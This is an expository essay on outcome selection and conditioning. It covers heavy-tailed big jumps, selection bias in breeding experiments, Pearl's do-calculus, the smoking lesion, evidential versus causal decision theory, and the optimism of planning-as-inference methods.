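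x² + (8 − x)² = 2(x − 4)² + 32.

The density of x is therefore proportional to e^(−(x − 4)²), so x is normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation √½, or about 0.71. The other variable has the same distribution. A split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as a split of 8 and 0.

Now take two independent Pareto variables with exponent 2 and minimum 1, meaning that each exceeds x with probability 1/x², and keep only the cases where they sum to 100. The density of a split into x and 100 − x is proportional to

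1 / (x³ (100 − x)³).

The share of cases in which one variable exceeds 90 is the integral of this from 1 to 10 divided by the integral from 1 to 50, which is 0.5235/0.5324, or 98.3%. A split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as an even one.

This is the principle of a single big jump. When a sum of such variables is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is large. This usually happens with heavy tails. A distribution is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, like the normal and exponential distributions, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, like the Pareto and lognormal distributions. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. That average is the denominator in the tilting formula, so a heavy-tailed distribution can't be tilted upwards, and the Gibbs principle can't be used for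 high averages. Cator and Ferrari note that the excess may then go to a single part, which physicists call condensation.

Looking at the parts one at a time can hide a big jump, so one has to look at whole runs. If one of a thousand parts is enormous in every kept run, any given part has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that one, and on its own it looks almost the same as it would without selection.

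Rhee (2019), in *Understanding Rare but Catastrophic Events via Heavy-tailed Large Deviations*, calls the two patterns the conspiracy principle, under which everything goes slightly wrong, and the catastrophe principle, under which a few things go very wrong. Rhee's main point is that a single jump is only a special case. For a random walk of n steps, each of which exceeds x with probability x^−(α+1), the probability of a rare event shrinks roughly as

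n^(−αJ),

where J is the smallest number of jumps that can bring the event about. With α = 1 and a thousand steps, an event that takes one jump has a probability of the order of 10⁻³, and one that takes three jumps 10⁻⁹, leaving constant factors aside.

Rhee applies this to an insurer that goes bankrupt if its losses reach a certain level. With heavy-tailed claims, the usual cause is one huge claim. A reinsurer can take over the largest claims, so that no remaining claim exceeds a set limit. If that limit is at least a third but less than half of the bankrupting loss, bankruptcy takes at least three large claims and becomes far rarer. With light-tailed claims, the same arrangement makes practically no difference, because bankruptcy already came from many slightly large claims. Whether capping the largest single event helps therefore depends on which kind of path dominates.

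*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) shows that even a light-tailed variable can produce a big jump. If f is the variable's density and d is the sum, the density of a split is proportional to f(x) f(d − x). This product is largest in the middle if the logarithm of f bends downwards far out in the tail, and largest at the two ends if it bends upwards. The paper compares two light-tailed densities, proportional to e^(−x−√x) and e^(−x+√x). The first has the thinner tail, yet it produces the jump. For a sum of 100, one variable exceeds 90 in about 64% of cases with the first density and 4% with the second. The ordinary exponential distribution lies exactly between them because every split is equally likely, which makes the figure 20%.

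When their average is very high, some light-tailed variables contribute to it even more evenly. According to *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016), they all behave alike in this case.

In practice, the shape of the tail has to be estimated from data, which are scarcest at the extremes. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, finds that 2,167 large fire insurance claims from Denmark are consistent with Pareto exponents between about 1.1 and 1.8, an even heavier tail than in the example above. For 40 losses from windstorms, formal tests had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution, but Klar's plot suggests that the losses don't follow one. With so few losses, it would be risky to rely on either result to predict what a far larger total would look like.

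### Why the likeliest path can look strange

People who hear that an event will happen in its least unlikely way may expect something that looks normal. Often it won't.

One reason is that many unlikely paths can together be more probable than the likeliest single path. Suppose the likeliest single way for the mother to get out of the burning building within three minutes is that a fire engine happens to be passing, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. There are also 50 people who might turn up at the right moment (a plumber, a cousin, someone returning a ladder), each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Together they have a chance of 1 in 200, so five out of six early rescues involve one of these people. Whichever one it is, the story sounds like a remarkable coincidence. Nobody could reasonably have predicted the person with the ladder, but "some unexpected visitor" would have been a good prediction.

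Any run, like any ordinary day, looks improbable if described in enough detail. A run's odd details are therefore no evidence that runs of its kind are unlikely.

The other reason is that people think only of what someone would do deliberately. The wish in the burning building sounds safe for the same reason, because people think only of what a rescuer would do. Nobody plans to have a cousin drop by unannounced, so people don't consider that possibility, however often it happens. Steinsaltz similarly argues in Nautilus that people often underestimate the likelihood of unusual events because they consider only the most ordinary-looking ways those events could occur.

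One of Steinsaltz's examples is extreme old age. In a simple model of ageing, a person's vitality drifts up and down at random but mostly down, and their risk of death rises as it falls. In a typical model of this kind, someone who reaches 110 is more likely to have kept unusually high vitality by chance than to have declined in the usual way and been lucky not to die.

Plants whose seeds sometimes lie dormant for an extra year are another example. If the weather varies, a few family lines will, by chance, stay dormant in just the worst years, and those lines leave exponentially more descendants. Anyone who traced a living plant's ancestry would find one lucky accident after another, because most of the lines without them died out.

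### Coincidences and time travel

Philosophers have also debated whether strings of accidents are credible. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), David Lewis describes Tim, who travels back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, has practised, and has a clear view, but his grandfather lived on, so he must fail. Lewis thinks he fails for some commonplace reason, such as a sudden noise, a missed shot or a loss of nerve, and that no mysterious force is needed to protect the past. Tim can kill his grandfather in the sense that he has the means and the skill, but not in the sense that doing so is consistent with what happened.

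Paul Horwich, in *Asymmetries in Time* (1987), accepts that this is consistent but doubts that it is likely. If many people went back determined to kill their ancestors or their younger selves, all of them would have to fail, through a long run of unconnected accidents such as jammed guns and slips on banana peels. Experience suggests that such runs don't happen, so Horwich concludes that we have reason to doubt that people will make such trips.

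Nicholas J. J. Smith replied in *Bananas Enough for Time Travel?* (1997) that travel to the past doesn't entail an unusual number of coincidences, and that even if it did, the coincidences would not make such travel unlikely.

We can test these claims with the least-unlikely-path rule if we assume that the consistent histories keep their ordinary relative probabilities. Lewis's account doesn't require this, but the photon experiment by Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues works that way. Suppose an assassin as good as Tim fails once in a hundred attempts. After a single attempt, the consistent histories contain a plain miss or a jammed gun, and nothing bizarre.

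The probability that a hundred independent attempts all fail, as they must, is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Suppose the time machine also has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down for good before the first trip. That breakdown is as likely as three failed attempts in a row and 10¹⁹⁴ times as likely as a hundred. Nearly all the consistent histories then contain one broken machine and no banana peel. This is the failure that Moravec expected, and it supports Smith's first claim. Selection works against long runs of coincidences whenever a single event would make them unnecessary.

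Horwich could answer by supposing we know that all hundred attempts took place. That rules out the breakdown, but a shared cause is still more likely than a hundred separate ones. For instance, somebody could have bent the rifle sight before the first attempt, which would spoil them all. The consistent histories are mostly filled with unrelated accidents only if no shared cause is possible. The plants are an example, because no single event could replace a thousand generations of survival, so their ancestry really is a long run of luck.

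The calculation supports Horwich's practical conclusion fairly well. Histories with a hundred determined assassins have almost no weight, so we shouldn't expect to see them. But the calculation undermines the further inference that time travel itself is unlikely, because histories with time travel and few assassins lose very little weight. Smith's second claim is harder to test this way, because it depends on whether the failure rates of ordinary assassins are evidence about time travellers, and the calculation assumes that they are.

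### A procedure for finding the dominant path

The following steps apply to any selector whose base distribution one can estimate at least roughly.

1. List the classes of path that end in the target. Group them by what has to happen, and include accidents, other people's actions, faulty measurements and anything else that nobody would choose.
2. Estimate how probable each class was before selection, from records where they exist. If records also show how often the target occurs, compare that with the sum of the classes. When the target occurs in 1% of cases and the listed classes add up to 0.4%, most of the paths are missing from the list.
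3. If the target depends on a total, work out how likely many small shifts are to reach it, and how likely one large event is. If no single event is large enough, find the smallest number of events that would be.
4. Divide each class's probability by the sum of them all, counting runs that fit several classes only once. The result is the share of kept runs that will take that path.

Suppose a charity has a thousand donors whose yearly gifts average $100 and follow an exponential distribution, so the total is usually about $100,000. In one year out of 200, a rich supporter dies and leaves the charity another $150,000. An Outcome Pump keeps only the years in which the total reaches a set target.

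| Target | Chance that ordinary gifts reach it | Kept years with a bequest |
|---|---|---|
| 3% above the usual total | 17% | 3% |
| 8% above | 0.7% | 43% |
| 10% above | 0.1% | 83% |
| Double | About 10⁻¹³⁵ | Practically all |

With the 3% target, the donors are all slightly more generous than usual and little else changes. With the 10% target, the pump mostly selects years in which somebody has died. The selection strength is about 165 for the 10% target and only 200 for doubling the total, so it is a poor guide to what happens at higher targets. Once one large event dominates, a much more ambitious target may be hardly any rarer.

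The estimate in the second step is the weak point. If the charity has kept records for 50 years, there is a 78% chance that they contain no bequests. Someone who relied only on these records would conclude that donations can't double, and would miss the only path by which they do.

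## Checking what else changes with the target

In the charity example, a rich supporter's death brought in the money. Selection also changes things that don't help reach the target, if they tend to occur together with something that does. Statisticians call this selection bias. Predicting these side effects requires knowing how each variable was related to the target before selection.

Selecting for a target doesn't change the probability of an outcome that is independent of it. If H is independent of the target T, then P(H and T) = P(H) × P(T), and dividing by P(T) gives P(H | T) = P(H). For example, an Outcome Pump could select for a rescue with a strength of a billion without making any lottery ticket more likely to win, provided the lottery is independent of the rescue.

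### Independent causes of the same result

Selection can make two independent causes related. Suppose a fire crew arrives in time in 20% of runs and, independently, a neighbour helps in 10%. The mother gets out of the burning building if at least one of these happens, and only then. The table shows 1,000 runs.

| | Before selection | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Crew and neighbour | 20 | 20 |
| Crew only | 180 | 180 |
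| Neighbour only | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 720 | 0 |

Before selection, a neighbour helps in 10% of the runs with a crew and in 10% of the runs without one. Among the kept runs, a neighbour still helps in 10% of those with a crew, but in 100% of those without one. This is Berkson's paradox. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson showed in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can look related in hospital records, because either one can put a person in hospital.

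Selection makes both causes more common, raising the fire crew's share of runs from 20% to 71% and the neighbour's from 10% to 36%. It also makes them substitutes, so a pump that rejected every run with a fire crew would keep only runs in which a neighbour helped.

Someone who studied only the successful escapes might conclude that fire crews keep neighbours away, so the correlations used to predict side effects have to come from unselected runs.

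### How far a correlated variable moves

For measured quantities, the usual summary of a relationship is the correlation coefficient ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. Take two variables that are jointly normal, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. In runs where the target variable equals z, the other variable is still normal, with

mean = ρz and standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.2 and z = 3, the mean of the other variable moves up by 0.6 and its standard deviation shrinks slightly, to 0.98. Suppose harm begins at 5 standard deviations above the original mean. That point is now (5 − 0.6)/0.98, or about 4.5, standard deviations above the new mean. The probability of harm rises about 12-fold, from about 3 in ten million to 3.5 in a million.

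A target of "at least 3" also keeps runs that go higher, and the harm becomes about 17 times as likely. Selection this strong can make the harm at most about 740 times as likely, and it does so only when ρ = 1. With a negative correlation, selection makes the harm rarer.

The gap between the actual increase and the ceiling widens as the target gets harder. At z = 6 and the same correlation, the harm is about 180 times as likely as before, while the selection strength is about a billion.

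These figures depend on the normal distribution. With heavy tails, a single extreme cause can dominate the kept runs, and a correlation measured among ordinary runs may be a poor guide to them. Zero correlation doesn't guarantee independence either, because a variable's spread can change with the target while its mean stays the same.

### When extreme results indicate high variance

Sometimes the variable that changes with the target is variance. Suppose half of a large group of traders are skilled, and their yearly results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half have no skill and take large risks, so their results average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

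| Result of at least | Skilled traders who reach it | Risk-takers who reach it | Skilled share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.00003% | 0.13% | 0.02% |

Keeping only the traders who at least break even raises the share who are skilled. Stricter targets lower that share, and the very best results come almost entirely from traders with no skill.

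Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) found the same pattern in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They modelled a game of 50 rounds in which a player's success depended partly on skill and partly on the result of the round before, to a degree that varied between players. Players who won almost every round had usually done so because each success led to the next, and the players with the most successes were on average less skilled than those who had won somewhat less often.

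The reversal happens only when some traders' results vary more than others'. If the two groups had the same standard deviation, the skilled share would keep rising with the target. Selecting for ability from the top of a ranking therefore requires knowing whether everyone in it was taking similar risks.

### Correlated responses in breeding

Breeders have practised outcome selection for thousands of years. They let animals mate and develop, keep the ones that turn out best, and breed from those. The side effects on other traits follow a standard formula. If breeders select on trait X, the average of trait Y changes in one generation by

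i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y).

- The selection intensity i is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in trait X, in standard deviations. It is about 1.75 when breeders keep the top 10%.
- h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from gene effects that parents reliably pass on.
- The genetic correlation r is the correlation between those inherited effects on the two traits.
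- σ(Y) is the standard deviation of trait Y in the population.

This is the ρz rule adjusted for inheritance. The intensity replaces z, and the other terms account for parents passing on only part of what made them stand out.

Suppose both heritabilities are 0.25, the genetic correlation is 0.4, and breeders keep the top 10%. Trait Y then moves by 1.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.18 standard deviations per generation, which is easy to miss in a single year. If none of the terms changes, the shift reaches 1.75 standard deviations after ten generations, and a problem that begins at 3 standard deviations goes from affecting 1 animal in 740 to about 1 in 9.

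Genetic correlations have several causes. In the lecture notes *Levels of Selection*, Sinervo (1997) gives the example of testosterone, which affects both aggression and muscle mass, as the differences between bulls and steers show. Past selection can also correlate traits whose genes are unrelated, which may be why garter snakes with certain colour patterns also flee in certain ways.

In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed more than 100 references on broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. They found that animals bred for high production tended to have more metabolic, reproductive and health problems. Their explanation is that an animal has limited resources, so if breeding directs more of them into growth or milk, fewer remain for fighting disease or coping with stress.

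The review was designed to collect undesirable effects, so we can't use it to estimate how often the side effects of breeding are harmless or good. *Stabilizing Selection for Pupa Weight in Tribolium castaneum* (1977) reports a good one. Experimenters selected flour beetles for average pupa weight for 95 generations. The selected beetles were less often sterile than beetles chosen at random, and their fertile matings produced more live offspring. The experimenters hadn't selected for fertility, but it was apparently associated with average weight.

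### Flour beetles bred for small populations

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* relies on another flour-beetle experiment, in which selection for small populations is said to have produced cannibalism. Michael Wade, who ran the experiment in the 1970s, started each population with 16 adults, counted the adults after 37 days, and used the smallest populations to found the next round. In a separate treatment, he used the largest. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, report that after nine rounds the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Cannibalism was more common in the small populations than in the large ones.

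Yudkowsky is therefore right that cannibalism increased, but the populations also shrank in other ways. Wade found higher cannibalism in some of the small populations, and slower development or lower fertility in others. According to *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* (Pointer, Gage and Spurgin, 2021), an egg takes about 30 days to become an adult at 30 °C, so a beetle delayed by little more than a week isn't yet an adult on the counting date and is left out. Lower fertility is close to what the early biologists had predicted, although it doesn't show that the beetles were giving up offspring for the good of the group.

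Yudkowsky adds that the beetles ate young females in particular. Pointer and colleagues instead describe a sex difference among the cannibals, with females more voracious than males. They also note that young beetles are easiest to sex as pupae, so a preference for eating female larvae would be hard to detect.

Much of the decline happened even without selection for small populations. Wade's control populations, which had no such selection, fell from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection among individuals continued within every population, and it can favour cannibals, which get extra food and have fewer competitors. In the populations selected for small size, both kinds of selection lowered the numbers.

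Restraint doesn't have this advantage. A gene for having fewer offspring spreads only if

C / B < F,

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F is the average relatedness between neighbours. With a relatedness of 0.1, the benefit has to be more than ten times the cost.

A list of paths drawn up before the experiment could have included cannibalism. Pointer and colleagues describe it as central to how flour-beetle populations regulate themselves, and adults that eat pupae are the most effective check on adult numbers. Differences in cannibalism between populations also last for tens of generations. *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird* cites experiments in which selection quickly produced flour-beetle strains with different rates of cannibalism. The early biologists could have predicted the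 result from the beetles' habits, without special insight into selection.

They would have needed to compare whole populations, though, because genetic correlations between populations can differ from those between individuals. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* found inherited differences between flour-beetle populations in size and emigration rate. It argues that selection among groups follows the genetic correlations between populations, just as selection among individuals follows those between individuals.

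A change that appears during selection isn't always due to selection. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, housed parasitic wasps in groups of five females and selected the groups that produced the most offspring per host. Population size didn't respond to selection, but the sex ratio changed. Female wasps adjust the sex of their offspring to their circumstances, and Dimond's results suggest they produce relatively more males after meeting other females, so housing them together may have caused at least part of the change. Only a comparison with unselected wasps in the same housing could separate the effect of housing from the effect of selection.

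### Laying hens selected by the cage

In hen breeding, whether the side effects were good or bad depended on what the breeder compared. Hens in crowded cages often injure or kill one another. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, put hens with the same father in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family. Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8% between the second and sixth generations.

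ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a popular account of such experiments, adds that egg production rose by 160% in six generations. Better survival probably explains much of the increase, since hens that die early lay few eggs.

The same account contrasts Muir's hens with a line bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Egg production in that line reportedly fell because the top layers had succeeded by attacking their cage mates. Muir compared his family-selected hens with an unselected line kept one to a cage. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper, compared the behaviour of the family-selected hens with that of the unselected line and a commercial strain, in cages of one and of twelve. These comparisons are better evidence that selecting whole families helps than that selecting the best hen does harm.

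The harm is plausible all the same, because a hen's output depends partly on her cage mates. In a cage of n hens, the average output changes by

change in own laying + (n − 1) × change in the effect on each cage mate.

Suppose selecting the best layers adds 10 eggs a year to each hen's own laying, but also makes her aggressive enough to reduce each cage mate's laying by 2 eggs. In a cage of nine, each hen gains 10 eggs and loses 16 because of her eight cage mates, so production falls by 6 eggs per hen even though the breeder picked the best layer every time.

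Experiments on other species have produced such reversals. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaf area reduced leaf area, and that selecting beetles for high emigration reduced emigration. In both cases the trait depended on interactions between individuals.

Muir's method was also unusually favourable to selection among groups. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, such selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related and rarely move between groups, and no survivor of a failed group breeds. A breeder can create all these conditions with cages, but they seldom occur together in nature.

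### What repeated selection can build

The side effects in these animals began with existing relationships, such as the beetles' habit of eating pupae or the hens' habit of attacking each other. An Outcome Pump always draws from the same base distribution, but breeding changes the distribution with each generation, because the new animals descend from those that were kept.

Suppose each of twenty genes has a helpful version that 10% of animals carry, independently of the other genes. One animal in 10²⁰ has all twenty, so in practice none do. If selection raises each share to 90%, 12% of animals have all twenty. If the full set also causes a disease, nobody could learn this from records of the first generation.

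Selection strength still limits how much more likely a trait can become in each generation, but the limit is relative to that generation's own probabilities. For organisms that simply copy themselves, the limits multiply across generations, so ten rounds of selection with a strength of 10 can make a trait up to ten billion times as likely as it would have been without selection. Sexual reproduction can exceed this limit, because each offspring combines the genes of two selected parents.

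Goldsby and colleagues saw new combinations appear among self-copying computer programs. They began with 400 groups of identical programs, which mutated as they copied themselves and competed for space within their group. A program could copy itself faster by performing one of five tasks, some of which increased its speed more than others. At regular intervals, the groups competed in sets of five, and the experimenters copied the group in each set that performed the widest variety of tasks. Groups performed an average of 4.5 of the five tasks when selection acted both within and between groups, compared with 0.8 when it acted only within groups.

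Some of the successful groups contained several lineages. In these groups, the lineages with the most highly rewarded tasks limited their own copying, so the others survived. This is much like the restraint that the early biologists had expected of animals. Restraint appeared here because a group in which one lineage crowded out the rest would have lost the variety that the experimenters were selecting for, whereas Wade's beetles could reach their target by eating their young.

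The programs also came to time their tasks to match the interval between contests, and they did worse when the experimenters changed that interval.

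## Separating chosen actions from luck

Correlations in unselected runs predict what selection will change. They are a poorer guide to what someone can achieve by acting, because selection changes luck as well as actions. To keep the two apart, write the result as

Y = f(A, U),

where A is the chooser's action and U is luck, or everything else. If U is detailed enough, the action and the luck together settle what happens.

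In the telephone example, the mother gets out in 40% of runs where someone calls the fire brigade and 10% of runs where no one does. Suppose a call never makes things worse and the chance of a call doesn't depend on luck. Then there are three kinds of luck.

| Kind of luck | All runs | Runs the pump keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She gets out with or without a call | 10% | 40% |
| She gets out only if somebody calls | 30% | 60% |
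| She stays inside either way | 60% | 0% |

A person who decides to call is subject to the luck shown in the middle column. The pump changes the luck itself, eliminating the hopeless cases. It also raises the share of runs with a call from 50% to 80%.

Conditioning on the target T raises the probability of every successful pair of action and luck by the same factor. Setting the action to a leaves the probability of each kind of luck, P(u), unchanged, so the chance of success is the total probability of the kinds of luck for which a works.

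Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to split the total reward of a run into the average reward, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of chance events (luck). In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected reward, so the difference in their rewards is entirely due to luck.

In the fire example, the average chance of rescue is 25%. Calling raises it by 15 percentage points, and not calling lowers it by 15. The pump raises it to 100%, and of those 75 points, 9 come from the action and 66 from luck. Someone who always calls gains 15 points from the action, more than the pump does, but none from luck.

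### Observing and intervening

Ordinary probability has no notation for setting an action from outside. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down. Conditioning on "the barometer reads low" gives the same forecast in both cases, which is wrong when someone pushed the needle.

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (first published in 1994), Pearl (2013) therefore writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after observing x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after someone deliberately sets x. Every variable in the model is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, so the probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its direct causes.

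An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. The factor for that variable drops out, so each history in which the variable has the chosen value gets the new probability

P(history) / P(x | direct causes of x),

and every other history gets zero. It follows that an intervention can affect only what lies causally downstream of it. Pushing the needle may mislead a sailor, but it can't change the air pressure. It also follows that for someone who already knows the direct causes of x, observing x and setting x lead to the same predictions.

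The pump also divides the probability of each history it keeps, but always by the same number, P(T). An intervention divides by a number that depends on the circumstances. That number is smallest where the action was least expected, so those histories gain the most. This is how an intervention keeps luck unchanged, as an example with a hidden common cause shows.

### The smoking lesion

Suppose smoking were harmless. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and, separately, gives many of them cancer. Out of 10,000 people, 2,000 have the lesion.

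| | People | Cases of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 1,600 | 800 |
| Lesion, doesn't smoke | 400 | 200 |
| No lesion, smokes | 1,600 | 16 |
| No lesion, doesn't smoke | 6,400 | 64 |

Cancer strikes 25.5% of smokers and only 3.9% of non-smokers. But half of the people with the lesion get cancer whether they smoke or not, and so do 1% of the others. If somebody made everyone smoke, the rate would be

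0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%,

and it would be the same if somebody stopped everyone from smoking. Pearl's formula gives this result by reweighting the table. To find the effect of stopping everyone, it multiplies the 400 non-smokers with the lesion by 5, since only a fifth of carriers don't smoke, and the 6,400 without it by 1.25. That brings back the original 2,000 carriers and 8,000 others.

Suppose an Outcome Pump keeps only the histories in which a given person stays free of cancer. The chance that this person has the lesion falls from 20% to 11.2%, and the chance that they smoke falls from 32% to 26.7%. Smoking becomes less likely only because the lesion does, since the smoking rate is still 80% among carriers and 20% among everyone else.

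Anyone who studied the kept histories would find fewer smokers in them and might give up smoking, but their risk would stay at 10.8% because smoking has no effect on the disease. The pump succeeds because it changes luck. It makes the lesion rarer and keeps only those carriers who happen to escape the disease.

Copying the actions from successful attempts can help when actions affect the result and the agent can observe the relevant circumstances. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that copying then shifts probability towards actions with above-average success. Brun (2026) proves in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of such problems, repeating the process leads to the best policy limited to the actions already in use.

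### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which of these probabilities a rational person should use when choosing. Let v(a, u) be the value of what happens when action a meets luck u. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by

Σ P(u | a) × v(a, u),

and causal decision theory ranks them by

Σ P(u) × v(a, u).

The evidential sum treats the action as evidence about luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker in 1978 to distinguish the probability that a result would follow if one performed an act from the probability of the result given that one performs it. They used the first to measure the act's usefulness.

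David Lewis's version averages over "dependency hypotheses", complete descriptions of how the things a person cares about depend on that person's actions. Here, a full specification of U serves as a dependency hypothesis because it fixes what would happen under each action.

Suppose smoking gives someone 1 unit of pleasure and cancer takes away 100. The evidential values are −24.5 for smoking and −3.9 for abstaining, so the evidential rule forbids smoking. The causal values are −9.8 and −10.8, so the causal rule permits it. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 essay, objects that the evidential rule recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Abstaining is evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, but it doesn't prevent the lesion, just as pushing a barometer's needle doesn't prevent a storm.

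The main evidentialist reply is the "tickle" defence, which Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed. A lesion can cause smoking only through something like a craving, which a reflective person can notice before deciding. Once they have noticed it, their decision gives no further evidence about the lesion.

The smoking rates in the table fit this story if, for example, 87.5% of carriers and 12.5% of other people have a craving, and 90% of those with a craving smoke, against 10% of those without. Someone who notices the craving then has a 32% risk of cancer whether or not they smoke, and someone who notices no craving has a 2.7% risk either way, so the evidential rule now permits smoking too.

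The defence depends on how well people know themselves. Lewis and others have objected that some people don't know their own desires or don't act on them, and that a theory of choice should guide these people too. Even for people who do know themselves, deliberation may not bring the two rules into agreement. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process, in which a person learns from their own changing inclination, and found that it can get stuck in indecision before the rules agree. In Huttegger's own models, deliberation doesn't get stuck this way, and the rules conflict only when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

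Other evidentialists accept the conflict and defend their rule, usually with Newcomb's problem. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. For a predictor that is right nine times out of ten, Huttegger calculates evidential values of $900,000 for taking the opaque box alone and $101,000 for taking both. The causal rule instead recommends taking both, because the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Evidentialists point out that people who take only the opaque box end up richer, and causalists answer that the game rewards irrationality.

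A selector follows neither rule. Suppose half of all players take one box, and we keep only the games that pay at least $1 million. Nine in ten of the remaining players took one box. If we instead keep only the games that pay more than $1 million, every remaining player took both boxes. This small change in the target reverses what most winners did, so even an evidentialist shouldn't simply imitate them.

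At least in the lesion case, the two sides agree about what causes cancer but disagree about what counts as a reason. Evidentialists don't think giving up smoking removes the lesion.

### Planning as inference

Researchers in robotics and control have met the same problem in planning software. They often treat planning as inference. They model how the world responds to actions, assume that the plan has succeeded, and compute which actions are likely given that success, which lets them use standard algorithms for probabilistic inference. But assuming success is a form of outcome selection within the model, so it makes lucky events more likely in the model, as well as actions that lead to success.

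Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard version. Each step of a run has a reward r, which is zero or negative, and an imaginary "optimality" variable that is true with probability e^r. Conditioning on all these variables being true gives each run a probability proportional to

P(run) × e^(total reward).

This is a graded target whose weight grows exponentially with reward. The method works well when the world has no randomness, but when it does, chance events turn out more favourably in the conditioned model than in reality.

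Suppose a driver can take a slow road at a cost of 3 or a shortcut across a frozen lake. The shortcut costs nothing if the ice holds, which has a probability of 10%, and 100 if it breaks. On average it costs 90. The inference method instead values the shortcut at

ln(0.1 × e^0 + 0.9 × e^(−100)) ≈ −2.3,

which beats the road's −3. If the driver was equally likely to take either route before conditioning, the lake now gets two-thirds of the probability. In the conditioned model, the ice practically never breaks.

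Levine attributes this to an unrealistic assumption of control. The method in effect lets the agent influence chance events, with a penalty that depends on how far they depart from their true probabilities. Here the penalty for making the ice solid is ln 10, or about 2.3, the usual KL divergence from conditioning on an event with a probability of 10%. This is less than the penalty of 3 for taking the road, so the method favors the ice, even though a real driver can't control whether it is solid.

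The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed. The calculation may change the probabilities of actions, but chance events and the starting state must keep their true probabilities. The value of a step then includes the ordinary average over what might happen next, and the shortcut is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−100) = −90.

The repaired planner takes the road almost every time. Levine shows that it comes as close to the conditioned distribution as possible while changing only the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Unlike the pump, which can guarantee its target because it can change everything, the planner can't guarantee its target because it has no control over the ice.

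The harm from the optimism depends on the target. With a hard target such as a rescue from the fire, conditioning multiplies the odds of calling by four, the true ratio of the success rates, so it favours the right action. But the forecast wrongly gives rescue a probability of 100%, so a planner that relied on it would have no reason to arrange a backup.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku et al., 2024) compares the kinds of inference previously used for planning and finds them adequate only when the environment has little randomness. It defines planning as a separate type of inference, with a parameter λ that sets the appetite for risk. As λ approaches zero, the method maximizes expected reward. On the frozen lake, it chooses the shortcut once λ exceeds about 0.77. At λ = 1, the shortcut is again worth −2.3, even though this method uses the true probability that the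 ice will hold. In a single decision like this one, a planner that overestimates its luck and a planner that likes risk can therefore make the same choice.

People who design such methods still face this problem. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, list "optimistic inference" among the known difficulties of the approach. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids it by inferring a distribution over policies, in which each policy's probability depends on its expected return. That return averages over good and bad luck, so a lucky run doesn't make a policy more probable.

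### When a model's own actions become evidence

A similar error can occur without any stated goal. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict what comes next in a record of events. If the record shows an expert at work, the model can act by generating the expert's likely next action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why this can go wrong when the expert knew something the model doesn't.

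In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens has the prize. Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random, since the expert opened each one half the time. If it then conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty:

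P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½.

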